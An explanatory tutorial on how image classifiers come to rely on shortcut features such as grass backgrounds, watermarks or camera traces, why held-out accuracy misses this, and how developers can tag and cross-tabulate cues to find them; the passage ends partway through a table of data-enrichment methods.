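# Detecting shortcut features in image classifiers and warning users about them

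## What a shortcut feature is, and why a good test score does not rule one out

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives it one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat". Engineers collect pictures that people have labelled, and a training procedure fits a rule to them, so nobody writes the rule by hand. The rule is usually a neural network, which is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. The fitted rule can rely on something that merely accompanies the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that classify cows correctly on grass but fail when a cow is on a beach. Grass is then a shortcut feature, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data and that the trained model uses, although nobody meant the model to recognise it. The cow itself is the intended feature,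 the one people wanted the model to use.

Researchers usually judge a classifier by scoring it on test pictures it was not trained on. A model can get an excellent score on this test while using a shortcut feature.

### A thousand photographs

Take an invented dataset of 1,000 photographs, 500 of dogs and 500 of cats. Whoever took them found most of the dogs in parks and most of the cats at home. So 490 of the dogs are on grass and 10 are indoors, while 10 of the cats are on grass and 490 are indoors. The task is to recognise the animal. Now consider a rule that ignores the animal altogether and outputs "dog" whenever the background is green. (Assume, to keep the sums clean, that nobody in this dataset owns a green sofa.)

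| Group | Photos | Share of dataset | Output of "green means dog" | Accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on grass | 490 | 49% | dog | 100% |
| Dogs indoors | 10 | 1% | cat | 0% |
| Cats on grass | 10 | 1% | dog | 0% |
| Cats indoors | 490 | 49% | cat | 100% |

The rule gets 980 of the 1,000 photographs right, or 98 percent. These proportions are extreme, but researchers do use them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares methods of correcting a classifier on several datasets of 1,000 images, built with exactly these four shares.

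Each row of the table is a group of images that have the same label and either all contain the cue or all lack it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides its datasets in this way. Dogs indoors and cats on grass are the minority groups, where the usual link between cue and label does not hold.

Suppose the developer sets aside a random 200 of the photographs for testing, as is standard. On average, they will include 98 dogs on grass, 98 cats indoors and two pictures from each minority group. The green rule gets 196 of them right, so it scores 98 percent again. A larger test set from the same parks and living rooms would only give a more precise estimate of that score. More training data of the same kind would not change the proportions either, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually contain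 many opportunities for shortcuts.

The score can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose a second classifier relies on the animal itself and is right 95 percent of the time in every group. On the 200 test photographs, it will usually score lower than the green rule, 95 percent against 98, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring model will usually pick the green rule.

Two other measures give a different ranking. Average group accuracy is the mean of the groups' accuracies, with every group counting equally regardless of size. For the green rule that is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4, or 50 percent, which is also its plain score on a test set with 250 photographs in each group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, which is 0 percent for the green rule. The animal-based classifier scores 95 percent on both measures. Using both is helpful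 because a coin toss also averages 50 percent across the groups, but it is right about half the time in each one, while the green rule is wrong about every dog on a sofa.

To compute either measure, someone has to sort the pictures by background, so they must already have considered that the classifier might rely on grass.

### What the training procedure measures

A network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel (red, green and blue). It turns this grid into one score per label through multiplication and addition, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities, such as 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". A loss function then measures how far the output is from the correct label. The most common one, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and very large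 when it is close to 0. The training procedure averages the loss over the training pictures, works out which small change to each adjustable number in the network would lower the average, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation.

For the thousand photographs the average splits by group:

average loss = 0.49 × loss(dogs on grass) + 0.01 × loss(dogs indoors) + 0.01 × loss(cats on grass) + 0.49 × loss(cats indoors)

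This sum does not distinguish the animal from the lawn. The label "dog" applies to the whole picture, grass included, so a change that makes the network respond to green pixels counts as much as one that makes it respond to ears, if both lower the average by the same amount. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, attributes this problem to the task itself, because the model receives images and labels but no information about what defines each class.

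A network that gives both labels a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.69. If it instead gives "dog" a probability of 0.98 on every green picture and "cat" a probability of 0.98 on every other picture, its average loss falls to about 0.10. Using the background alone therefore removes about 86 percent of the loss before the network has learned anything about the animal.

The rest comes from the uncertainty that the 20 exceptions create, which the network can remove either by learning to recognise dogs and cats or by memorising 20 photographs. Large networks have more than enough capacity to memorise them. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks that classified almost every training picture correctly, in every group, but still did badly on new pictures from the worst group. Delzer and Bender saw the same in most of their models. The 98 percent in the table is therefore the score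 of the pure green rule. A real network that uses grass may well reach 100 percent on its training data, so even a perfect training score does not rule out a shortcut.

Networks tend to use whichever cue is easier to learn, but *Navigating Shortcuts* points out that a model could in theory rely on the relevant features alone, since they are in the pictures too.

### Stars and moons

In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network, with three fully connected layers, to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to that of random guessing on pictures in which position no longer went with shape. It had learned to classify the objects by their position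 instead of their shape. This rule was not especially crude, because the network had to combine horizontal and vertical position to tell the two objects apart.

A classifier can solve the original task using at least three rules: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three rules work on test pictures that follow the training arrangement, so the test score can't show which one the classifier learned. Telling them apart requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses pictures that differ from the training pictures in some systematic way. Counting pixels fails when the objects vary randomly in size, and going by position fails when they appear in new places.

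Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by which pictures they fail on. Many rules fail on the training pictures. Others fit the training pictures but fail on new ones from the same source, which is overfitting. Memorising the 20 odd photographs would be an example. Shortcuts work on both sets of pictures and fail only when the source changes. Testing on held-out pictures is the standard guard against overfitting and a good one, but it doesn't protect against shortcuts when those pictures come from the same source, because the shortcut works just as well on them.

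Even a better learner could not have inferred from the training pictures that it should tell stars from moons by shape rather than position. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language essay in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, argues that position and shape are both valid solutions to the problem as posed, so there is no reason to expect the network to use shape. The people who set the task wanted it to use shape, but the training data did not reflect that.

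Geirhos and colleagues say in a footnote that a convolutional network, which scans an image with the same small filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut, because its design prevents it. (Elsewhere in the same paper they write, more cautiously, that convolutions make it harder to use location.) Even with the same pictures and the same link between position and label, a convolutional network would not depend on that link.

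### A correlation in the data and reliance by the model

People often confuse whether the dataset contains a link between the cue and the label with whether the trained model uses that link.

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the dataset but may not hold elsewhere. *Navigating Shortcuts* defines the term by the classifier's purpose, so a correlation is spurious if it ties the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. If the task were to sort photographs into "outdoors" and "indoors", grass would be relevant and a dog would be spurious.

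The same survey distinguishes two origins for these correlations. Some exist in the world, so even a fair sample would contain them. Waterbirds, for example, really do spend more time near water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when every photograph of a waterbird bears one photographer's signature. The thousand photographs could involve both. Dogs may well spend more time on lawns than cats do, but a ratio of 49 to 1 is probably due in part to where the photographer went.

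Definitions of a spurious correlation differ on whether it can be perfect, and the difference matters in practice. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) requires the same cue to occur with more than one label, as grass does with 490 dogs and 10 cats. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that a perfect correlation can be spurious too, which seems right. If all 500 dogs were on grass and all 500 cats indoors, the green rule would score 100 percent and no photograph in the dataset would contradict it. A definition should cover this case because it is worse than an imperfect correlation.

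The second question is about the model, and counting photographs cannot answer it. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) defines a separate quantity for each question. Both use mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. The first is the information the cue carries about the label. In the thousand photographs it is 0.86 bits, where 1 bit would mean that the background completely determines the label. The second is the information the cue carries about the model's output.

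The second quantity, the information a model's outputs share with the background, distinguishes the two kinds of model only on pictures in which background and animal are independent. A network that recognises every animal perfectly outputs "dog" for 490 of the 500 grass pictures because 490 of them show dogs. Across this set of photographs, its outputs therefore share 0.86 bits with the background, even though it does not use the background. When background and animal are independent, the figure is zero for the perfect recogniser and one bit for the green rule.

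To allow this sort of comparison with real photographs, Kim and colleagues sorted a public collection of dog and cat pictures by the animal's colour. One training set had bright dogs and dark cats (10,047 images), and the other had dark dogs and bright cats (6,738 images). In the test set, colour was not linked to species. A model that learned to classify by colour from the first training set would misclassify every image in the second.

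Even a full description of the data and the type of network does not determine which shortcuts a model will use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that a single training set-up can produce many models with equally good test scores that behave very differently in use. In some cases, models picked up different shortcuts even though their training differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting values. Two engineers could train the same network on the same thousand photographs and get the same test score, yet one model could rely on grass much more heavily than the other.

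D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the data practically force a model to use the shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around a skin lesion that they judge to be cancerous. The marks may reflect knowledge that the image itself does not contain, so a model must use the ink to get the best possible score on such data. In the dog and cat example, the animal alone determines the label. A model without the shortcut could match or beat the green rule, but the training procedure has no way to ensure that it produces such a model.

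A model can also rely on a shortcut that is absent from the developer's own photographs. Developers often start from a network that somebody else has trained on other data, and *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, warns that shortcuts in such a network can carry over to the tasks built on it. A count that finds no shortcut in the developer's photographs is therefore stronger evidence about the photographs than about the model.

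### Other names for the problem, and who needs the warning

Researchers often call reliance on a shortcut feature the "Clever Hans" effect, after a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that it was reacting to the questioner's involuntary movements. A Clever Hans model likewise gets its right answers from a cue that nobody meant to give it.

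Other research communities study much the same problem under the names shortcut learning, simplicity bias, group robustness, distributionally robust optimisation or invariant risk minimisation, and those who think in terms of cause and effect use the term confounders. Delzer and Bender complain that researchers mostly cite work from their own community. A developer who searches under only one of these names will miss methods published under the others.

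The developer needs to know about a shortcut first and can do the most about it, because they have access to the photographs, the training code and the network. An auditor, who checks a model that somebody else built, may be able to run it on new pictures without seeing the training data. A warning such as "check dogs indoors" would help the auditor much more than a score of "98 percent on held-out data", which is close to useless to them.

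The person who relies on the output usually sees one picture and one answer. Suppose a veterinary practice uses the green rule and photographs every patient on an indoor examination table. The rule outputs "cat" each time. If 60 of 100 patients are dogs, it is right about only the other 40, whatever its advertised accuracy. Medical classifiers can also depend on things the user controls. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes an algorithm that was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant when the picture included a ruler. A doctor who knew that could retake the photograph without the ruler.

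Users cannot tell from a model's confidence that it is relying on a shortcut. Kim and colleagues compare the problem to what earlier researchers called "unknown unknowns", cases in which a model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. For the dog on the examination table, a network that relied on the background would give "cat" a probability of 0.98, the same as for a real cat on a sofa.

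## Deciding which cues to suspect

Besides grass, many other features of the thousand photographs might correlate with the label, such as leads, cushions, the time of day or the make of the phone. A developer does not have time to test them all, so it helps to know which cues networks tend to pick up and which have misled classifiers before.

The most important properties of a cue are how reliably it goes with the label and how easily a network can extract it from the pixels. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these predictivity and availability. In the thousand photographs, the animal's shape is more predictive than the green background, because shape is right 100 percent of the time and the background 98 percent. But the background is more available. A network can detect a lawn by averaging the colour of the picture, whereas to recognise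 a dog it has to combine edges from many places, in every pose and from every angle.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to produce networks that use easy cues and neglect harder ones. *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how networks change during training, reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between the average pictures of the classes, then how pairs of values vary together, and only later more complex patterns. In our dataset, the average dog picture is much greener than the average cat picture, which is a difference of the first kind.

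### A worked case with two cues

Reduce each photograph to two numbers. Let green be +10 for a lawn and −10 for anything else, and let shape be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The 10 stands for ease: the background fills most of the picture, so its signal is larger. Green points to the correct label in 980 photographs and shape in all 1,000. The network is as small as a network can be:

score = a × green + b × shape

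A positive score means "dog", and the final step turns the score into a probability. Training starts with a and b at zero, so every picture gets a probability of one half for each label.

With cross-entropy, each picture pushes a weight by the probability that the network gives to the wrong label, multiplied by the size of the cue. The push is upward if the cue points to the correct label and downward if it does not. Averaged over the dataset, the first pushes are:

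push on a = 0.5 × 10 × (0.98 − 0.02) = 4.8

push on b = 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5

The score multiplies each weight by its cue again, so green's part of the score grows 96 times as fast as shape's (48 against 0.5). If the training steps are small, the next stages look like this:

| Probability of the correct label when green is right | Green's part of the score | Shape's part of the score | Push on b |
|---|---|---|---|
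| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 97% | 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The last column shows why the network learns shape more slowly than green. Once green alone gives a probability of 0.98, the network assigns 0.02 to the wrong label on the 980 ordinary photographs and 0.98 on the 20 exceptions. The push on b is then 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.04, less than a twelfth of its starting value. Half of that comes from just 20 photographs. The other 980 also show the shapes of dogs and cats, but the network learns little about shape from them because it already classifies them correctly.

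*Gradient Starvation* (2020), which takes its title from a term coined in earlier work, formally defines this effect. One cue starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. In the paper's simplest experiment, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When a slight shift of the points opened a thin gap between the classes, the network could reach a negligible loss from horizontal position alone, and it ignored vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual remedies for overfitting did not change this.

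A spurious cue can starve the intended feature without preventing the network from learning it. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that stronger or simpler spurious cues slowed the learning of the intended feature, but that networks sometimes learned the two over overlapping periods. It also found that networks kept the spurious cue after they had fully learned the intended feature.

In the two-number case, the model would eventually learn to use shape, because nothing else can correct the 20 exceptions. A real photograph offers thousands of other numbers, and a network can memorise each exception from chance patterns in them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, used data with a perfectly reliable cue, an easy cue that was ten times as large but only 90 percent reliable, and 298 numbers of pure noise. A linear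 model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. On test data in which the easy cue was wrong 90 percent of the time, its accuracy was below 40 percent, and it did no better than chance even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

The model had used the easy cue for the ordinary examples and the noise for the exceptions. It had only 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so an oversized network did not cause this. Puli and colleagues trace the result to cross-entropy training, which approaches the solution with the smallest weights that still achieve a fixed margin on every example. A cue ten times as large needs a weight only a tenth the size.

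### How far ease can outweigh reliability

The factor of 96 follows from a more general rule. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023) proved that early in the training of a two-layer network, a cue's contribution to the output grows with its squared strength times a difference of two counts. The difference is the number of pictures in which the cue accompanies the label minus the number in which it accompanies the other label. For green and "dog" that is 490 − 10 = 480, and for shape it is 500. The extra 2 percent of reliability therefore makes hardly any difference early on, while a tenfold advantage in strength multiplies the contribution by 100.

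Yang and colleagues also observed this on coloured digits, where most examples of each digit share one colour. The output of a small convolutional network depended almost entirely on colour until the second pass through the data.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) expresses the trade-off as an inequality. The network learns the spurious cue faster at first if β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>, where β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> are the strengths of the spurious and the intended cue and α is the share of pictures in which the spurious cue agrees with the label. At 98 percent agreement, 2α − 1 is 0.96, so the spurious cue has to be only slightly stronger than the intended one. At 75 percent it is 0.5, so the spurious cue has to be more than twice as strong.

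These results concern the start of training. Hermann and colleagues measured what the finished network relied on, and compared it with what the best possible classifier for the same data would rely on. Their intended cue was 90 percent reliable, and the competing cue was at most as reliable. When the competing cue was easy enough, networks relied on it more than on the better cue, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, unlike the linear model of Puli and colleagues, perhaps because the data Hermann and colleagues used contained no noise to memorise.

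Their theory, for a simplified two-layer network, gives a rough way to weigh a cue's availability against its reliability. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of availability and separation, where separation is the distance between the classes along that cue. A 98 percent reliable cue has a separation of 2.05 and a 90 percent reliable one has a separation of 1.28, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue is more than 1.6 times as available as the other.

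In images, a cue's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied on the larger object even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. They also tested networks on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks better at recognising birds on mismatched backgrounds, such as waterbirds on land. The lawn in a dog photograph is both large and colourful, which is a reason to suspect it as a shortcut.

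Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, varied the cue's reliability instead. They trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on the "wrong" background. When half of the landbirds in training were on water, the network recognised 98 percent of such landbirds in the test. This fell to 95 percent when a quarter were on water, and to 78 percent when 5 percent were. When none were, the network still recognised 34 percent, so it had learned something about birds. Our dataset, with 2 percent of its dogs indoors, falls between the last two cases.

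The number of photographs matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + number of pictures × bits per picture that the rule leaves unexplained

The green rule leaves 0.14 bits per photograph unexplained, or 141 bits for the whole dataset. A rule based on shape leaves nothing unexplained but takes longer to describe. On this account, the shape rule is better only if its description is less than 141 bits longer than the green rule's. With 10,000 photographs in the same proportions, that limit rises to about 1,410 bits. If every dog were on grass and every cat indoors, the green rule would also leave nothing unexplained, and it would be better than the shape rule however many photographs there were.

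Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digits that had a colour and a small watermark. The colour was easy to learn but less reliable, while the watermark was highly reliable but drawn from a bank of patterns that the network had to memorise. As the dataset grew, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on the digit, and then to the watermark. The dataset sizes at which they switched correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. A developer with a small dataset should therefore suspect simple cues first, and one with a very large dataset should also consider complex ones. Real networks switch gradually and mix cues, which the theory does not yet cover.

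The choice of optimiser can also affect how much a classifier relies on a shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent, the classic method, with Muon, a newer optimiser that leads models to learn several cues at a more even pace. On images of digits with an added spurious pixel, gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint and Muon did better when it was bright, so switching optimisers does not protect against shortcuts in general.

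### Colour, size, shape and texture in competition

To find out which cues are easy for a network to learn, researchers have built datasets in which several cues work equally well. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used simple drawings in three classes. In training, each class had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so any one of these was enough for a perfect score. The test pictures mixed these cues, so that one picture might have the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3. The class the network chose then showed which cue it was using.

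Scimeca and colleagues found that all three types of network they tried relied on colour far more than on any other cue. A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) used colour almost exclusively, and their accuracy on the other cues was one in three, no better than guessing. A small convolutional network, ResNet-20, also used size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was left out, size took its place. Two training runs can lead to different shortcuts, as D'Amour and colleagues showed, but the order here hardly changed over ten random starts, so some cues are very likely to become shortcuts.

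In the same test on photographs of faces, ethnicity ranked first, then gender, then age. None of the three fully explained the networks' accuracy on pictures like those in the training set, which suggests that the networks were also using a cue nobody had labelled.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a hint of this order in untrained networks. They fed coloured, textured shapes into networks with random weights and tried to read each property from the activations with a simple linear classifier. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. When they trained networks on pictures in which two properties predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. In some layers, shape became harder to read than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

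Networks can also rely on an easy cue when more accurate cues are available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on data with one simple cue that allowed 95 percent accuracy and many complex cues that each allowed 100 percent. The networks scored about 95 percent on test data, and scrambling the simple cue reduced their accuracy to chance. When the researchers removed the simple cue from the training data, networks of the same size learned the complex cues from the same number of examples and scored 100 percent, so the original networks had enough capacity and data to learn them too.

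Shah and colleagues repeated the idea with pictures. They stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car for one class, and a 1 on a photograph of a truck for the other. Four well-known convolutional networks used only the digit, and swapping the photographs at random did not change their predictions. One of them reached 95.4 percent accuracy on the vehicles alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies this result. It uses spectral analysis to rank the components a network has learned, and finds that networks do attend to the vehicle photographs. A network may thus contain information about the animal even when its predictions depend on the lawn, which matters for correcting the network.

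It is less clear where texture ranks. Networks trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled web photographs, tend to classify by texture, whereas people go by shape. But *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that the same types of network learned shape as easily as texture on other data, and traced the bias to training on ImageNet. For dogs and cats, fur texture might be a fair part of the intended feature anyway.

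### Patterns that people do not notice

Some shortcuts, unlike colour and size, are not visible even to a person who looks for them. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad, smooth changes of brightness (low frequencies) to fine stripes and grain (high frequencies). A frequency shortcut is a small set of these patterns that is enough for the network to recognise a class.

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues built four artificial datasets, each with one class confined to a single band of frequencies. The network learned that class first every time, even when its band was the highest. In classification, the network learned the most distinctive frequencies first, whether low or high, whereas earlier work on networks that predict continuous values had suggested that such networks learn low frequencies first.

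The researchers then trained networks on ten classes from ImageNet. Zebra pictures have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird pictures have less energy than the other classes at almost every frequency. Networks learned both classes early. For container ships and Siamese cats, the researchers kept only the 5 percent of frequencies that mattered most to the network, and it still classified the pictures correctly. When they kept only those frequencies in pictures from other classes, its predictions shifted towards "container ship" and "Siamese cat". Larger networks and common forms of data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies) did not fully prevent such shortcuts.

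### A checklist with documented cases

The experiments suggest looking first for cues that are large, colourful or very regular. Past failures show where such cues come from.

| Source of the cue | What to look for in the dog and cat photographs |
|---|---|
| Background | lawns, sofas, floors, the examination table |
| Added marks | watermarks, date stamps, a shelter's logo |
| Place and manner of collection | dogs from one website and cats from another, different seasons or lighting |
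| Camera and file | phone or camera model, compression, resizing |

The search for suspect cues should continue after the first shortcut is found. In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that this majority acted as a separate shortcut. The paper's measure of availability missed a cue that the network learned later than another.

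**Backgrounds.** The best-known examples are probably the cow that a classifier misses on the beach and the wolves that a model recognised by the snow behind them. The cow example is an illustration with three photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image tagger gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for the photograph taken on an alpine pasture, but did not list "cow" among its top five labels for the two taken by the sea.

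The same paper's measurements are stronger evidence. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 fixed wildlife cameras and trained a classifier on pictures from ten of them. It was wrong on 19 percent of new pictures from the same places and 41 percent from new places, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8 and 20 percent, but the rate was still more than twice as high in new places. Some background remains in the crops, but lighting and viewpoint also change with location, so scenery doesn't account for all of the lost accuracy.

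**Added marks.** A copyright tag on horse photographs is one famous case, and coloured patches in skin-lesion photographs are another. In the training data that Le and colleagues used, a patch appeared in 47 percent of the 11,840 benign images and in none of the 1,571 malignant ones. They tested the networks on malignant lesions with and without an inserted patch, and ResNet-18 recognised 57 percent without the patch and 37 percent with it. Every training image with a patch was benign, but images without one could be benign or malignant. A developer who looks only for cues that appear in nearly all of one class and almost none of the other could miss a cue like this.

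**Place and manner of collection.** In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from one and 1.2 percent from the other. They measured performance as the chance that a random image with pneumonia scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from a third.

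DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found the same problem during the pandemic. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), they showed that networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding cues and failed at new hospitals. When images of sick patients come from one source and images of healthy patients from another, any difference between the sources is a potential shortcut. Our dataset would have this flaw if we downloaded the dog photos from a breeders' site and the cat photos from a shelter's.

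The X-ray studies provide data on this danger, which people often illustrate with a story about an army that trained a network to detect tanks. In the story, the network seemed to work perfectly until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. Gwern Branwen collected versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. The versions differ in the weather, the army and the decade.

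In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that cameras and image software leave in the pixels. They recompressed ImageNet's training pictures with 22 different JPEG settings, assigned one setting to each class, and varied how often a picture received its class's setting rather than a random one. As the link between class and setting became stronger, networks relied more on the compression traces. Their accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same artificial link. A developer who tests only on files processed like the training data would therefore see only the improvement.

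The networks also became better at identifying how a picture had been resized and which make of camera took it, although only the JPEG settings had been tied to the labels. They had apparently become more sensitive to low-level traces in general. If dog owners sent in phone pictures and a shelter photographed its cats with a dedicated camera, looking at the photographs would not reveal the cue, but checking the file data might.

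### Large pretrained models

Many of the pretrained networks that developers start from are encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers. The developer then trains a small classifier on those numbers or adjusts the whole network. In theory, pretraining may give some protection against shortcuts. Marty and colleagues argue that it shortens the description of complex rules, so a network might need fewer photographs to switch from relying on the lawn to relying on the animal.

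On the evidence so far, pretraining does not remove the problem. Le and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, including two vision transformers. On the skin lesions, the transformers averaged 83 percent accuracy but scored 16 and 12 percent in the worst group, lower than any of the three convolutional networks. These models are modest by current standards, and the researchers did not tune them for the worst group.

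Encoders trained on far larger collections also learn shortcuts. Stojnić and colleagues examined about 40 million captioned web images that still carried camera data, and grouped the captions into 6,238 topics. Camera settings varied with topic. Football pictures, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then trained networks to match images with captions, the method behind the widely used encoder CLIP, on three sets of 6.4 million images that differed in how closely camera settings followed topic. Encoders trained on the set with the closest link were consistently the most affected by camera differences.

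Shortcuts don't come only from labels and captions. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, found that such shortcuts are widespread in image models trained without labels. Classifiers built on these models lost accuracy when the data shifted in plausible ways, and the researchers attribute much of this to how the models learn rather than to the data alone.

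Encoders differ, however, and earlier tests found DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels, to be among the least sensitive to camera traces. Its training randomly changes the colours of pictures, blurs them and turns some grey. When Stojnić and colleagues added the same three alterations to the training of an ordinary ImageNet classifier, its sensitivity to compression and camera traces fell sharply. Developers choosing an encoder would therefore do well to check which alterations its training used before they look at its benchmark scores.

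## Checking and enriching the data before training

Before training, a developer can list possible shortcut cues, such as lawns, leads, date stamps and the make of the phone, and check which ones correlate with the label. This involves tagging every photograph for each cue, cross-tabulating the tags against the labels, and ranking the cues by how much information each gives about the label. The counting takes minutes, but tagging takes most of the work and introduces most of the mistakes.

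### Cross-tabulating and ranking

For grass, the thousand photographs give this table:

| | Grass | No grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Cats | 10 | 490 | 500 |

Of the 500 photographs with grass, 490 show a dog, so P(dog given green) = 0.98. Across all the photographs, P(dog) = 0.5.

That probability is a poor basis for ranking, because it ignores how often the cue occurs. Mutual information takes account of both. It is the drop in uncertainty about the label when one learns whether the cue is present:

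mutual information = H(label) − H(label given cue)

H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. With 500 dogs and 500 cats, H(label) is 1 bit. The labels split 98 to 2 among the green photographs and 2 to 98 among the others, so in both cases the remaining uncertainty is

−0.98 × log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 × log₂ 0.02 = 0.14 bits

and grass carries 0.86 bits out of a possible 1. Now suppose that 150 of the dogs and none of the cats wear a lead, and that 50 photographs of each animal have a date stamp.

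| Cue | Dogs with it | Cats with it | P(dog given cue) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 490 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.86 bits |
| Lead | 150 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 bits |
| Date stamp | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

A lead is a perfect sign of a dog, but 850 photographs don't have one.

A cue with a low figure can still cause errors, though. The coloured patches in the skin-lesion data that Le and colleagues used carry only about 0.10 of a possible 0.52 bits, but inserting one made a network miss more malignant lesions. It is worth sorting the list by each column in turn and checking the top entries each time.

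Very small scores can arise by chance. With 1,000 photographs, the standard chi-squared approximation implies that about one unrelated tag in a thousand will score above 0.008 bits. The lead scores well above that threshold, while a tag at 0.005 bits falls below it.

Counting one cue at a time also misses cues that predict the label only in combination. In the toy experiment with stars and moons, horizontal and vertical position would each score zero bits, although together they determine the label. *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (2024) extends the count to such combinations, for example how often landbirds and waterbirds each appear with both a beach and an ocean. This makes the list longer, since a hundred tags make 4,950 pairs, and about five of those would pass the 0.008-bit threshold by chance alone.

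### Where the tags come from

One form of data enrichment is adding information to a dataset to make a shortcut visible. Different kinds of added information can reveal different things.

| Addition | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata, such as camera model, date and source | Links to how and where people took the pictures | Anything in the scene |
| Captions and tags from a vision-language model | Objects, settings, weather, visible marks | Details the model leaves out, traces in the file |
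| Object masks, which outline the animal | Differences between backgrounds, separately from the animal | Cues inside the outline, such as a collar |
| Attribute labels, which people assign | Properties that need judgement, such as age or pose | Whatever is not on the form |
| Cue-strength scores | How much of a cue a picture contains | Cues for which nobody has a measure |

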